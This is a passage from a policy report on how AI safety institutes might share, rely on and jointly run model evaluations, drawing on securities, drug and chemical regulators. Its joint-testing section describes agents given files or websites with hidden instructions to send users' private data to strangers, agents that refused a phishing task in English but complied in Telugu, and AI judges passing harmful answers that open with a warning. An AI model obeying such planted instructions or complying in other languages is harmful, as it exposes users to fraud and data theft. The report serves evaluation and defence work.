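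2. Ask whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security, for example by showing criminals how to misuse a model.
3. If both answers are no, share it with the whole Network by default. If either answer is yes, hold it back from the Network for now, though a trusted ally might still receive it. Otherwise, decide case by case.

| Information | Main worry | Outcome |
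|---|---|---|
| Test software | None serious | Share by default |
| Definitions of an AI incident | None serious | Share by default |
| Detailed test methods | A leak could show attackers how to bring out a dangerous ability | Case by case |
| Pre-release results, once the model is out | The developer may object to the details | Case by case |
| Pre-release results, before the model is out | Rival companies or countries could use them | Hold back |

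Asking the first question protects institutes' access to models. Adan and colleagues expected companies to be less willing to make voluntary agreements if they knew an institute would pass the results on.

The procedure is too strict in one respect, because a single yes is enough to withhold information, however useful it is. Suppose British testers find, two weeks before release, that a model can break into software that hospitals in all ten jurisdictions use. The finding would be dangerous if it leaked, so the institute would withhold it, even though the other governments need it to protect their hospitals. The institute could instead tell every member which software needs repair without revealing how the model broke in. Thurnherr also recommends dividing the categories more finely.

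Thurnherr expected the framework to need frequent revision, and parts of it are already out of date. The Network's first best practice document, finished in July 2026, includes advice on getting a model to show its full abilities, so some of what Thurnherr put in the middle group is now public. The British and American institutes have also become less reliable sources, because one lost access to a major model for weeks and the other stopped publishing its research.

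Thurnherr also thought that developers' trust would matter less if the two institutes gained the power to demand information. Neither has that power, but the EU's AI Office gained it in August 2026. The Office now depends less on developers' goodwill, though an institute that sends it a finding may worry that the finding will be used in an enforcement case.

### The Canadian case for openness

Canada's institute treats withholding information as the exception. It gives its reasons in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 paper for the Network from ISED, the ministry that houses the institute. Evaluators should at least disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

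Readers can easily misread a score without these details. In the Canadian example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other questions of the same kind, its score would probably fall between 74% and 89%. A second model that scores 87% may therefore be no better, but a government that saw only the two scores would probably prefer it.

The Canadians would withhold methods of attacking a model's safeguards and dangerous content such as questions about making weapons. They would also keep back a large part of any set of test questions, because public questions may end up in developers' training data, and a model that has already seen them can score well without having the ability being tested. Evaluators can still describe how they built the set and publish a few invented examples.

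Thurnherr's two questions do not cover this last danger. A set of harmless questions in Bengali is neither proprietary nor useful to criminals, so all ten members would receive it by default, even though a leak could ruin it as a test. Institutes should therefore also ask whether a leak would make the test useless.

The two approaches also differ on how far to trust the Network. The Canadian institute divides recipients into the public, trusted bodies, and developers. It counts the Network's members among the trusted bodies, which could receive methods of defeating safeguards through a secure channel. Thurnherr's procedure would share such methods with the members only after a decision on each case, if at all. Which approach is better depends largely on how well ten separate offices can keep these methods secret.

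### How each extra recipient adds risk

Suppose ten member institutes hold a document, and each has a 2% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks it in a given year is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. No one knows the real figure for any institute, but each added recipient raises the total risk unless that recipient is perfectly secure.

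A careless recipient adds far more risk than a careful one. If one member had a 10% chance of a leak and the other nine had 2% each, the chance of at least one leak would be 25%. Raising that member to the others' standard would cut it to 18%, while excluding one of the careful members would cut it only to 23%.

The risk of sharing a secret also depends on how long it must be kept. A pre-release result may be sensitive only for the six weeks before the model comes out, and the chance of a leak among ten members in that time is about 2%. Instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon may stay dangerous for years, and over five years the chance of a leak is 64%. Thurnherr's most restricted group therefore includes some secrets that are fairly safe to share, although leaking even a short-lived secret could make the developer stop trusting an institute.

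### What smaller circles cost

Members can lower the risk by sharing with fewer institutes, but those left out then have to run the test themselves or do without an answer. The table assumes that all ten institutes want to know whether a certain released model can help with a cyberattack.

| Institutes sharing the result | Chance that one of them leaks it within a year | Tests needed if every outsider runs its own | Members with no answer if no outsider does |
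|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 6% | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10% | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 18% | 1 | 0 |

If a test costs £100,000 and only three of the ten offices share the result, the ten will spend an extra £700,000 between them when the other seven repeat the work. Restricting the result may not make a leak less likely, either. If the seven test the model competently, they will find the same weakness, all ten offices will know about it, and the chance of a leak will be back at 18%.

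Small circles therefore suit information that outsiders cannot find for themselves, such as results on unreleased models and developers' trade secrets. For models that anyone can test, hiding results mostly wastes money on repeated tests. Some repetition is worthwhile, and Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture" in which every institute relies on the same methods. But members should choose which tests to repeat, so they need to know which tests exist. A private list of the model, subject and date of each test, with unreleased models added on release, would be enough and would reveal very little.

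### The securities regulators' memorandum

Stock market regulators have shared confidential evidence under a single agreement since 2002. If someone in one country manipulates share prices through a broker in another, the investigating regulator can ask its foreign counterpart for the broker's records. IOSCO, the regulators' international organisation, drew up the agreement after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the agreement cites as a reason for closer cooperation. According to the Financial Stability Board's short summary, *IOSCO Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2012), the agreement mainly covers the help regulators owe each other, how they handle requests, what they may use the information for and how they keep it confidential.

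A regulator must pass a review before it can sign IOSCO's memorandum of understanding. IOSCO's *MoU FAQS* lists questions for applicants about secrecy laws that might stop them from answering requests, permitted uses of the information, and confidentiality. A verification team checks the application, and a screening group then recommends whether to admit the regulator. A regulator that fails can join a separate list by formally committing to seek the necessary changes in its country's law. At the end of 2024, 130 of 157 eligible members had signed. Seven ordinary members had not, and six of those were on the separate list.

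The agreement began with eight signatories, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. IOSCO counted 526 exchanges of information in 2006 and 6,359 in 2024, when there were about 49 per signatory. Part of the growth must come from the larger membership, and the count does not show how complete or prompt the answers were. Still, regulators probably would not send thousands of requests a year if they seldom received useful answers.

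IOSCO has found it harder to add duties later. In 2017 it opened an enhanced version of the memorandum that requires stronger investigative powers. By the end of 2024 only 32 jurisdictions had applied, and IOSCO had set up a working group to find out why others had not. The institutes would probably do better to start with a few duties that all ten can meet.

The institutes could copy the entry test almost unchanged. Before an institute received sensitive material, a team from two other members would check its security, who else in its government could demand the material, and whether its country's freedom of information law would force it to publish. An institute that failed would get a list of problems to fix, and perhaps help fixing them.

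The duty to answer requests needs more adjustment. Securities regulators can usually compel companies to produce records, but most institutes can offer only what they already hold. Fraud investigators also usually know what to ask for, whereas an institute cannot request a finding from a test it doesn't know about. Institutes would therefore have to volunteer their most serious findings. IOSCO has faced a version of this problem, and in 2024 its screening group wrote guidance on giving unsolicited help.

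### How drug agencies came to share trade secrets

Drug regulators exchange factory inspection reports, which can describe secret manufacturing processes. From 2003 the EU's authorities sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complete reports, but the FDA removed trade secrets from its own unless the company agreed to their release, according to FDAnews' *FDA, EMA Agree to Expanded Sharing of Inspection Information* (2017). This imbalance ended on 23 August 2017, when the two sides signed the commitment announced in the European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017).

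American law allows the FDA to give a foreign government certain trade secrets, under limited circumstances. The head of the FDA first certified that the European Commission's health department and EMA had both the authority and the "demonstrated ability" to protect them. In the text published by the FDA, the two European bodies made several promises in return:

- They will use the exceptions in EU transparency law to refuse public requests for the material.
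- They will use trade secrets from inspections only for civil and administrative regulation.
- They will tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament seeks the material, unless that would harm the court's or parliament's inquiry, or if a change in EU law would prevent them from keeping their promises.
- They will pass trade secrets to a national agency only if that agency has its own arrangement with the FDA.

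The last promise made the system slow to spread. *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reported that the FDA still had to sign an agreement with each EU country before that country could see unredacted reports.

The commitment creates no rights or duties under international law. It relies on each side's domestic law and on the threat that a leak could end the exchange. AI safety institutes could make a similar commitment without a treaty. The Network's EU member, the AI Office, would start with an advantage because it is part of the Commission, so the same transparency law and exceptions apply to it.

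Limits on use would also ease the worry about enforcement. The AI Office could promise not to fine a developer on the basis of another institute's report alone. If a report alarmed the Office, it could use its own powers to examine the model. Developers might still object, since the report would have prompted the examination, but the AI Office could not reasonably promise to ignore a serious danger.

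The FDA could share trade secrets without the company's consent because a law allowed it to, but most institutes hold developers' secrets under voluntary agreements, so they need the developer's permission to share them. They should get it before testing begins, by writing into the access agreement which institutes will see which parts of the report and when. A developer is more likely to agree before it knows the results.

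### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments, AI companies and research organisations agreed to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also agreed to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

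| Network members | Signed? |
|---|---|
| Britain, Canada, France, Japan | Yes |
| Australia, European Union, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United States | No |

This reflects the Dutch government's list of 10 November. The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has neither Britain nor Japan, but the declaration remains open to new endorsements, so a missing name may not mean a refusal. The United States did not sign either, which looks more deliberate because its Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not.

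The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and this seems right about its terms for publishing. The signatories set no deadline, named no host for the repository and did not define "non-sensitive", so a government could keep its promise while publishing almost nothing. The repository could also include protocols for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws. Canada signed the declaration, but its own institute advises evaluators to keep such methods from the public when they would help attackers.

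The declaration is still useful to the institutes. Britain has promised to use a standard format, and so have OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models it tests. British testers can cite the declaration when they ask either company to approve a public summary.

### The bilateral route

Pairs of governments can share material that is too sensitive for a public repository. When Britain and Canada renewed their AI partnership on 13 October 2026, they agreed to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the UK government. Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members already have vetted staff and secure systems, so the two institutes do not need to build their own. Adan and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2024 that methods for national security tests might best stay among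 institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

The drawback is that membership in this circle is based on old alliances rather than on who needs the information. Six of the Network's ten members are outside Five Eyes, including Japan, France and South Korea. If British testers found that a model's safeguards failed in Korean, an arrangement built on Five Eyes would make it easier for them to tell New Zealand than South Korea.

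Building a network from bilateral agreements would be hard, because ten members would need 45 of them to cover every pair. The members could instead sign one memorandum, with an entry test like IOSCO's, and keep bilateral channels for the few items that only intelligence partners should see.

### A template for a shareable report

Institutes could avoid many arguments by deciding who receives each part of a report instead of classifying the whole report. The template below starts from the Canadian list of minimum contents. The example is an invented test, in Bengali, of the cyber safeguards on a model already on the market.

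| Field | Example entry | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To help governments decide whether to buy the model for Bengali-speaking users | Members, then the public |
| Model and settings | Version, date, standing instructions, computing budget | Members, then the public |
| Method | 200 harmful requests, each sent once; software scored the answers and a Bengali speaker checked 50 | Members, then the public |
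| Result | Refused 120 of 200 (60%, probable range 53–67%); in English, 184 of 200 (92%, range 87–95%) | Members, then the public |
| Limits | A determined attacker would try each request many times | Members, then the public |
| Interests | The developer gave free access and commented on a draft | Members, then the public |
| Test questions | The full set; ten harmless samples for the public | Members that have passed the entry test |
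| Attack methods | Wordings that got past the safeguards | The developer and the second tester |
| Withheld | What is missing, why, and the date of the next review | Members, then the public |

The developer should receive the result at the same time as the members. The public has to wait, because attackers who read the result would know to try Bengali. The institute could publish once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after 90 days if it has not, a common limit among researchers who report software flaws. If each member has a 2% yearly risk of a leak, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of the ten institutes leaks the result during those 90 days is about 5%. For an unreleased model, only the lead, the second tester and the home authority would see the report before release, but urgent warnings like the one about hospital software would be shared more widely.

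The members could settle their San Diego disagreement about templates by standardizing these nine fields and letting each institute add anything else in an annex. The field for withheld material should never be blank. An institute that has withheld nothing should write "nothing", so that readers can tell a complete report from one with parts missing.

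## Relying on another country's tests

An institute that receives another's report can repeat the test, use the report as one piece of evidence, or accept the findings and skip its own test. Drug and chemical regulators have accepted foreign findings for decades, but only after years of preparation. The institutes have barely begun the equivalent work for AI.

### Reliance, recognition and harmonised rules

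Under reliance, an authority uses another authority's findings as evidence but makes its own decision. Since October 2025, EU drug authorities have been able to rely in this way on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States. According to EMA's *Q&A on impact of EU-USA Mutual Recognition Agreement on marketing authorisation applications* (2025), the authorities decide case by case whether to postpone an inspection they would normally carry out while assessing a medicine.

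Under mutual recognition, each authority accepts the other's tests or inspections in place of its own, without debating each case again. The EU and the United States do this with inspections of most drug factories in each other's territory.

According to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*, Israel harmonised its rules with the EU's before their agreement began operating in January 2013. It put the relevant EU legislation into effect and adopted the EU's factory standards, inspection procedures and forms.

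Only the EU's AI Office has binding rules to enforce, so harmonising rules would do little for the institutes at present. Their practical choice is between reliance and recognition.

### How the FDA assessed 28 European authorities

The EU and the United States first agreed to recognise each other's drug factory inspections in 1998. The American text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), provides for "normal endorsement" of inspection reports after a transition period for determining whether the two sides' regulatory systems were equivalent. They never fully put this into practice. The FDA recalls in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) that both sides sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record.

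They tried again in 2014 and agreed on a new version in 2017, published as *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) in the Official Journal of the European Union. The EU had only one American agency to assess, but the FDA chose to assess every EU country's authority separately, because each has some discretion in applying EU law. The agency went through these steps with each one.

1. Auditors from other European countries examined the authority while FDA staff observed. In the first such audit, British and Norwegian auditors examined Sweden's inspectors, according to RAPS (2017), a professional body for regulatory staff. The auditors watched the inspectors at work in a factory and used a checklist of 78 indicators.
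2. The authority sent the FDA the audit report, four of its own inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors responsible, its procedures, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and a list of its factories.
3. The FDA had 70 days after translation to decide whether the authority was "capable". It considered the authority's legal powers, resources, staff skills, handling of conflicts of interest and ability to protect the public from bad medicines. The authority did not need to follow the FDA's own procedures.

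If the FDA turned an authority down, it had to explain what needed fixing, and the authority could then apply again.

| Date | Human-medicine authorities recognised so far |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 |
| 1 June 2018 | 14 |
| 28 November 2018 | 20 |
| 11 July 2019 | 28 |

The dates come from EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), and the totals include Britain, which was then in the EU. Under the terms the negotiators set, recognition could not begin on 1 November 2017 unless the FDA had assessed at least eight authorities, and it reached eight that day. The agreement would lapse if the FDA had not assessed every authority by 15 July 2019, provided the authorities had sent their papers on time. The FDA finished four days early, so the threat of losing the agreement probably helped.

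Both sides kept the right to refuse a particular report if they give reasons, such as inconsistencies in it or a defect that has since appeared in the product. They can inspect a factory themselves after notifying the other side, whose inspectors may come along. They can also suspend their recognition of an authority. The FDA requires an audit of each European authority every five to six years, and may send observers.

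Under the agreement, accepting a report means relying on the facts in it. If French inspectors find mould in a factory, the FDA can accept that finding but decide for itself what to do about the factory's products. A similar arrangement would suit governments that disagree about how much risk from AI to accept.

### How many inspections the agreement saved

Abdoo (2019), then the FDA's associate commissioner for global policy, reports in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* that by December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. EU authorities had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA 14 at theirs. In a quote in a trade news item, *MRA*, the FDA credits its mutual recognition agreement with the EU for a 25% reduction in its routine EU inspections in 2019.

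More recent American figures conflict.

| Count of foreign partners' inspections | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reports to Congress, routine inspections | 206 | 392 |
| FDA reports on drug quality | 198 | 61 |

The figures reported to Congress come from the FDA's *Inspections of Establishments* for 2024 and its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for 2025. EU sites accounted for 177 of the 206 inspections in 2024 and 368 of the 392 in 2025. The lower 2025 figure comes from the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, and the corresponding 2024 figure from GMP Publishing's *FDA*, a summary of the previous edition. The reports to Congress also cover animal drugs and more biological products, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain why their count nearly doubled while the other fell by two-thirds. The quality report separately mentions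 69 partner inspections that the FDA used in 2025 to evaluate factories named in pending drug applications.

None of these counts measures savings directly, because a European inspection saves the FDA a trip only if the FDA would otherwise have gone. The FDA still inspected 227 drug and device sites in the EU in fiscal 2025, against 234 the year before, but those totals include devices, which the agreement doesn't cover. Inspections can also fall because of staff shortages. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the FDA made 36% fewer drug inspections in 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had less investigator capacity. Abdoo acknowledged that an expert committee had found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work.

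The institutes could avoid this confusion by listing their planned tests before they see anyone else's results, and then counting the ones they cancel.

The agreement has also grown slowly. Abdoo warned in 2019 that extending it could take time, because other products often come under different European inspectorates. The FDA began recognising authorities for veterinary medicines in May 2023 and finished in May 2026. The agreement still doesn't cover human vaccines or human medicines made from blood plasma. According to EMA, the two sides postponed their decision on these products because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

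### Chemical tests that count in every OECD country

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has a broader system for chemicals. Under a 1981 decision, each member must accept safety data produced in any other member country if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in twenty member countries can pay for one study of the pesticide's effects on fish and submit it to all twenty.

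The guidelines specify how to do each test. In the standard test for short-term poisoning of fish, the laboratory keeps fish in several concentrations of the chemical for 96 hours, counts the deaths and calculates the concentration that kills half of them. The laboratory principles cover honesty and record-keeping, and require a written plan, one person responsible for the study, a separate quality check and an archive of the raw data. American regulators introduced similar rules in the late 1970s, after discovering that a large testing company, Industrial Bio-Test, had falsified studies.

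Each country inspects its own laboratories, and teams from other countries periodically review how well it does this. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and South Africa, take part on the same terms. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals, of which this system is the main part, saved governments and companies about €309 million a year after costs. The OECD was assessing its own work, and the figure depends on how many tests countries would otherwise have repeated, but even half that amount would be a large saving.

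As with drug factories, the countries share the data but draw their own conclusions. Two governments can read the same study of a pesticide's effects on fish and disagree about whether to ban the pesticide.

Countries can rely on each other's chemical safety tests because the chemical and the test both stay the same. A laboratory in Japan can check that its sample is the substance that a German laboratory tested, and neither needs special skill for measurements such as counting dead fish. A test guideline can take years to write and still be useful for decades. Since laboratories use the same methods repeatedly, regulators can learn something about hundreds of studies from one inspection of a laboratory.

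### Are AI evaluations ready?

The Network's *Best Practice*, which its members finished in July 2026, is the closest thing the institutes have to a test guideline. It is advice for outside evaluators, including private firms, and the members did not write it as a basis for recognising each other's results. It covers automated evaluations, in which software scores the answers, and mostly concerns ready-made tests of what a model can do.

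The Network's members based their document on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations by CAISI, the American institute. When CAISI asked for comments on the draft, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The Network's document takes its main design principles from the draft: make results comparable, test under realistic conditions and control costs. It also refers readers to the draft for much of the detail, so the shared guidance depends partly on a text that one member can revise alone.

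**Objectives.** Evaluators should first write down why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure and explain why the chosen test measures it. This part of an evaluation is the most ready for other institutes to recognize. If Canada's institute has tested whether a model can answer graduate-level biology questions, and Japan's wants to know whether the model can help a novice in a laboratory, Japan's institute can see from the stated objective that the test did not measure this.

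**Comparable settings.** The members want evaluators to score every model's answers by the same criteria. They allow more freedom in how evaluators obtain the answers, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. This freedom is sensible for a single evaluator, but it means that two institutes can both follow the advice and get different results, as the Network's joint exercises have also found. Reported results can also differ because institutes summarize them differently. A model that solves a task in 30% of single attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time, so one institute could correctly report 30% and another 83%.

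Evaluators often have to adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, a process called elicitation (CAISI's draft calls it performance optimisation). If they adjust on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The members therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

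Holding questions back makes the final score less precise. Suppose two institutes each have 200 questions and keep 50 for the final score. If the model's true success rate is 70%, an institute's score will usually fall between about 57% and 83%. Two institutes with different sets of 50 could report 62% and 78% without either making a mistake. They could remove much of this difference by using the same 50 final questions, which a recognition agreement would have to specify.

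Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the grading software's results, the model version, the host and all the settings. These logs could serve the same purpose as the raw data in a chemical laboratory's archive. An institute that doubts a result could read a sample of the logs for signs of cheating, such as the model finding the answers online, or for refusals that the software counted as inability. It could also check whether the host had run a degraded version of the model.

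To catch degraded models, the members tell evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. But an institute that looks for mistakes only when its results differ from the developer's will tend to end up matching them. An institute relying on another's tests should therefore ask to see the early results as well as the final ones.

### What the guidance leaves unsettled

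The members left out several kinds of test that matter most to governments.

| Type of test | In the Network's document? | What institutes would still need to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Yes | The final questions and settings |
| Open-ended answers scored by an AI model | Yes | The scoring model and how often people check it |
| Attacks on safeguards | No | How long and how hard testers should try |
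| Tasks for AI agents | No | Tools, surroundings, computing budget and number of attempts |
| Whole AI systems | No | Which system the result applies to |

In the British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking skills, for instance, an agent worked through a simulated company network. For agents, the members refer readers to other sources, including CAISI's draft. That draft may need more work too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on how reliably agents perform, which they considered directly relevant to the draft. An agent that completes a task once may fail on the next attempt, so evaluators have to measure consistency as well as success.

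Another country's tests are even harder to rely on when they cover whole systems. A hospital may connect a model to patient records and add its own filters, and a test of the model alone will not cover mistakes in those connections. In February the members agreed that evaluators should test systems, but did not settle how. Singapore's later paper recommends realistic test environments and a combination of software and human scoring, according to the AI Security Institute. Even with a good method, results would not transfer between different systems, since a test of a hospital system in Singapore is weak evidence about a tax advice system in Canada.

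The institutes also have no equivalent of the OECD's laboratory inspections. Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed something similar for private American auditors in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They want a federal body to accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to companies, so that developers cannot choose their own auditors. An international version would still need someone to check the government institutes.

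Institutes can already rely on each other's reports case by case. In the near term, recognition is realistic only for narrow tests with fixed questions and settings, run on models whose exact version both institutes can identify.

### Three objections to recognition

Test methods for AI can become useless within months. Two OpenAI models have already beaten the British institute's hardest simulated network, so that test no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one. If an agreement took five years to negotiate and put fully into effect, as the second attempt at an EU-US agreement did, it would cover tests that nobody still used. The institutes can instead recognise a method for a limited time, perhaps a year, and end recognition early if leading models start to get nearly everything right. They should also assess each institute's general competence separately, so that a new test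 does not require a new audit of the institute's staff and security.

Developers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name, so a model that passed a test in March may differ from the version people use in June. Each result should apply only to the version the institute tested, and lapse when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Anyone can confirm that two open-weight model files are identical, but with a closed model the institute has to trust the developer's version label or rerun a small part of the test every month to see whether the scores have changed.

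The most serious objection is that recognition spreads errors. If one institute wrongly concludes that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, and nine others accept this, ten governments will be wrong. Random spot checks reduce the danger. Suppose an institute runs 20 recognised tests a year and another institute repeats four of them, using its own tasks to avoid copying mistakes. Assuming a repeat always exposes an error in the original, the chance of finding at least one error is about 72% if five of the 20 results are wrong, but 20% if only one is. Spot checks will therefore usually expose a careless institute but miss an isolated error.

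For the most serious risks this isn't enough, and the members should keep a second team with different methods. For many other tests, though, an institute that doesn't accept a foreign result will have no result. For example, a small institute that would never have tested a model in Bengali loses no independent check by accepting someone else's test.

The FDA can send its own inspectors to a European factory whenever a report worries it, but an institute cannot check a foreign test of a closed, unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Institutes should therefore start by recognizing foreign tests of models already on the market. For unreleased models, they should treat each other's reports as evidence and run their own tests after release if they still have doubts.

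### From reliance to recognition

The institutes can build up trust in steps, with one type of test at a time.

| Stage | What the receiving institute does | Evidence it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case reliance | Reads each report, then decides whether to run its own test | A full report, the exact model version and a sample of the logs |
| Routine reliance | Normally skips its own test but repeats one in five | Matching conclusions when both institutes test the same models separately |
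| Recognition | Accepts results for a year, keeping the right to test | An audit of the other institute, including a test that the auditors watch |
| Network-wide acceptance | Accepts results from any institute that has passed an audit | A fixed method, regular audits and a year of spot checks with no serious error |

Simple refusal tests in different languages would be a good place to start, although the members left them out of their document. The tester sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests, each once, and counts the refusals. The method is almost as easy to specify as the fish test, and few institutes can cover many languages alone. Speakers of each language would still need to check a sample of the scores.

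Before relying on each other's results routinely rather than case by case, two institutes could each run such a test on three released models without conferring. The organisers should alter at least one of the models so that its safeguards fail in a known way. If both institutes find the flaw, and their other scores differ by no more than chance would explain, each has some reason to trust the other's next result. Agreement that three unaltered models are safe would be much weaker evidence, because both institutes might have missed the same problem.

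Audits would be expensive if every institute insisted on its own, since ten members would need 90 audits to assess one another. The European method needs only ten, one for each member. Two institutes would audit each member, and the others could send observers and read the report. The auditors could use most of the FDA's criteria, but would have to replace the one about legal power to inspect with one about whether the institute can get the models it needs and report what it finds.

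The American institute would probably have trouble with that last question today, since it has stopped publishing its research. The other members could still use any report it sends them as evidence, especially if they can check part of it on a released model. But they would have to wait to recognize its tests until an audit shows that its testers can share an unwelcome result without political approval.

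An institute should have to keep meeting the same standard after it is recognized. If it loses its budget or its freedom to report, the other members should suspend recognition and return to judging its work case by case. As in the EU-US agreement, they would normally continue to accept its earlier results unless they had a safety reason to reject them. But AI test results would lapse with the next model update, so when the members announce the suspension, they should also name the institute that will take over the testing.

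## Testing and inspecting together

Institutes that do not yet trust each other's reports can test a model together. The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises, all between November 2024 and July 2025. They wanted to learn how to test, and the models they used are now old, so the scores reveal little about current AI. Some regulators work together routinely, but European data protection authorities seldom use their legal right to do so.

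### The first two exercises

| Date | Leads | Models tested | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (cyber) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, cyber skills |
| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cyber) | Four unnamed models | Safety of AI agents in nine languages, cyber skills |

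In the first exercise, three institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same public set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4% from the American team, 94.8% from the British and 89.9% from Singapore. When the teams compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after corrections. Singapore might never have noticed the problem working alone, because 89.9% is a believable score.

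The teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the model on a reading test, and its scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. A government comparing two models tested by different institutes could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the models.

The members divided the second exercise by language. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them all on its testing platform, Moonshot. Speakers of each language at the other institutes then checked the answers. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English.

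A third AI model also judged the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on 5% or less of the answers in four of the ten languages. When they disagreed, the model had often accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

Local reviewers also found problems in the questions. Canada's institute, which checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid test under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

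In the cyber part, Britain ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and on a French test of 13,000 prompts. The members agreed on the instructions beforehand and used one platform, Britain's Inspect. This made the review faster than in November, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

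### The exercise on AI agents

All members except the United States took part in the third exercise, nine in total. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the main focus as "improving testing methods, not ranking models".

In the part on fraud and data leaks, two agents, Models A and B, each received 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or website containing a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, for example because two possible recipients had the same name.

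For the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Singapore ran the tests and led the analysis. France and Kenya contributed tasks, six members translated them, and reviewers in each language checked what the agents did. Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and Model B in 23%. The institutes ran each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 46% by about eight points either way. Many of the differences between languages therefore mean little.

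One of the tasks Kenya wrote told the agent to pose as a phone company's customer service and ask a customer to change a payment PIN through a fake link. Singapore ran the task on two agents, and Canada's institute, which covered Telugu, found that both refused in English and complied in Telugu.

Two other models, C and D, judged the agents' behaviour. The table shows how often they disagreed with human reviewers. For English, French, Korean, Hindi and Mandarin, each figure is the average of the fraud and data-leak figures.

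| Language | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| French | 15% | 24% |
| English | 16% | 25% |
| Korean | 17% | 22% |
| Farsi | 22% | 27% |
| Hindi | 26% | 48% |
| Telugu | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Kiswahili | 38% | 42% |
| Mandarin | 43% | 55% |

These figures come from sections that different institutes wrote, and some exceed the highest rates in the main analysis, 36% for Judge C and 41% for Judge D. In that analysis, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Mandarin figures seem to include cases that human reviewers could not classify, which the main analysis left out. The institutes therefore did not all calculate the same measure in the same way, even in a joint exercise.

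A matching total can also hide large disagreements. Japan's institute compared one judge with human reviewers on one agent's English tasks. The judge passed 66% of the responses to openly malicious requests, while the reviewers passed 49%. When the malicious instruction was hidden in a tool, the judge passed 26% and the reviewers passed 66%. These errors cancel out across all 156 tasks. The percentages imply that the judge and the reviewers each passed 88, although they disagreed on at least 30. An institute that checked only the overall pass rate would have found no difference between them.

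Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open models, E and F, two sets of hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the records.

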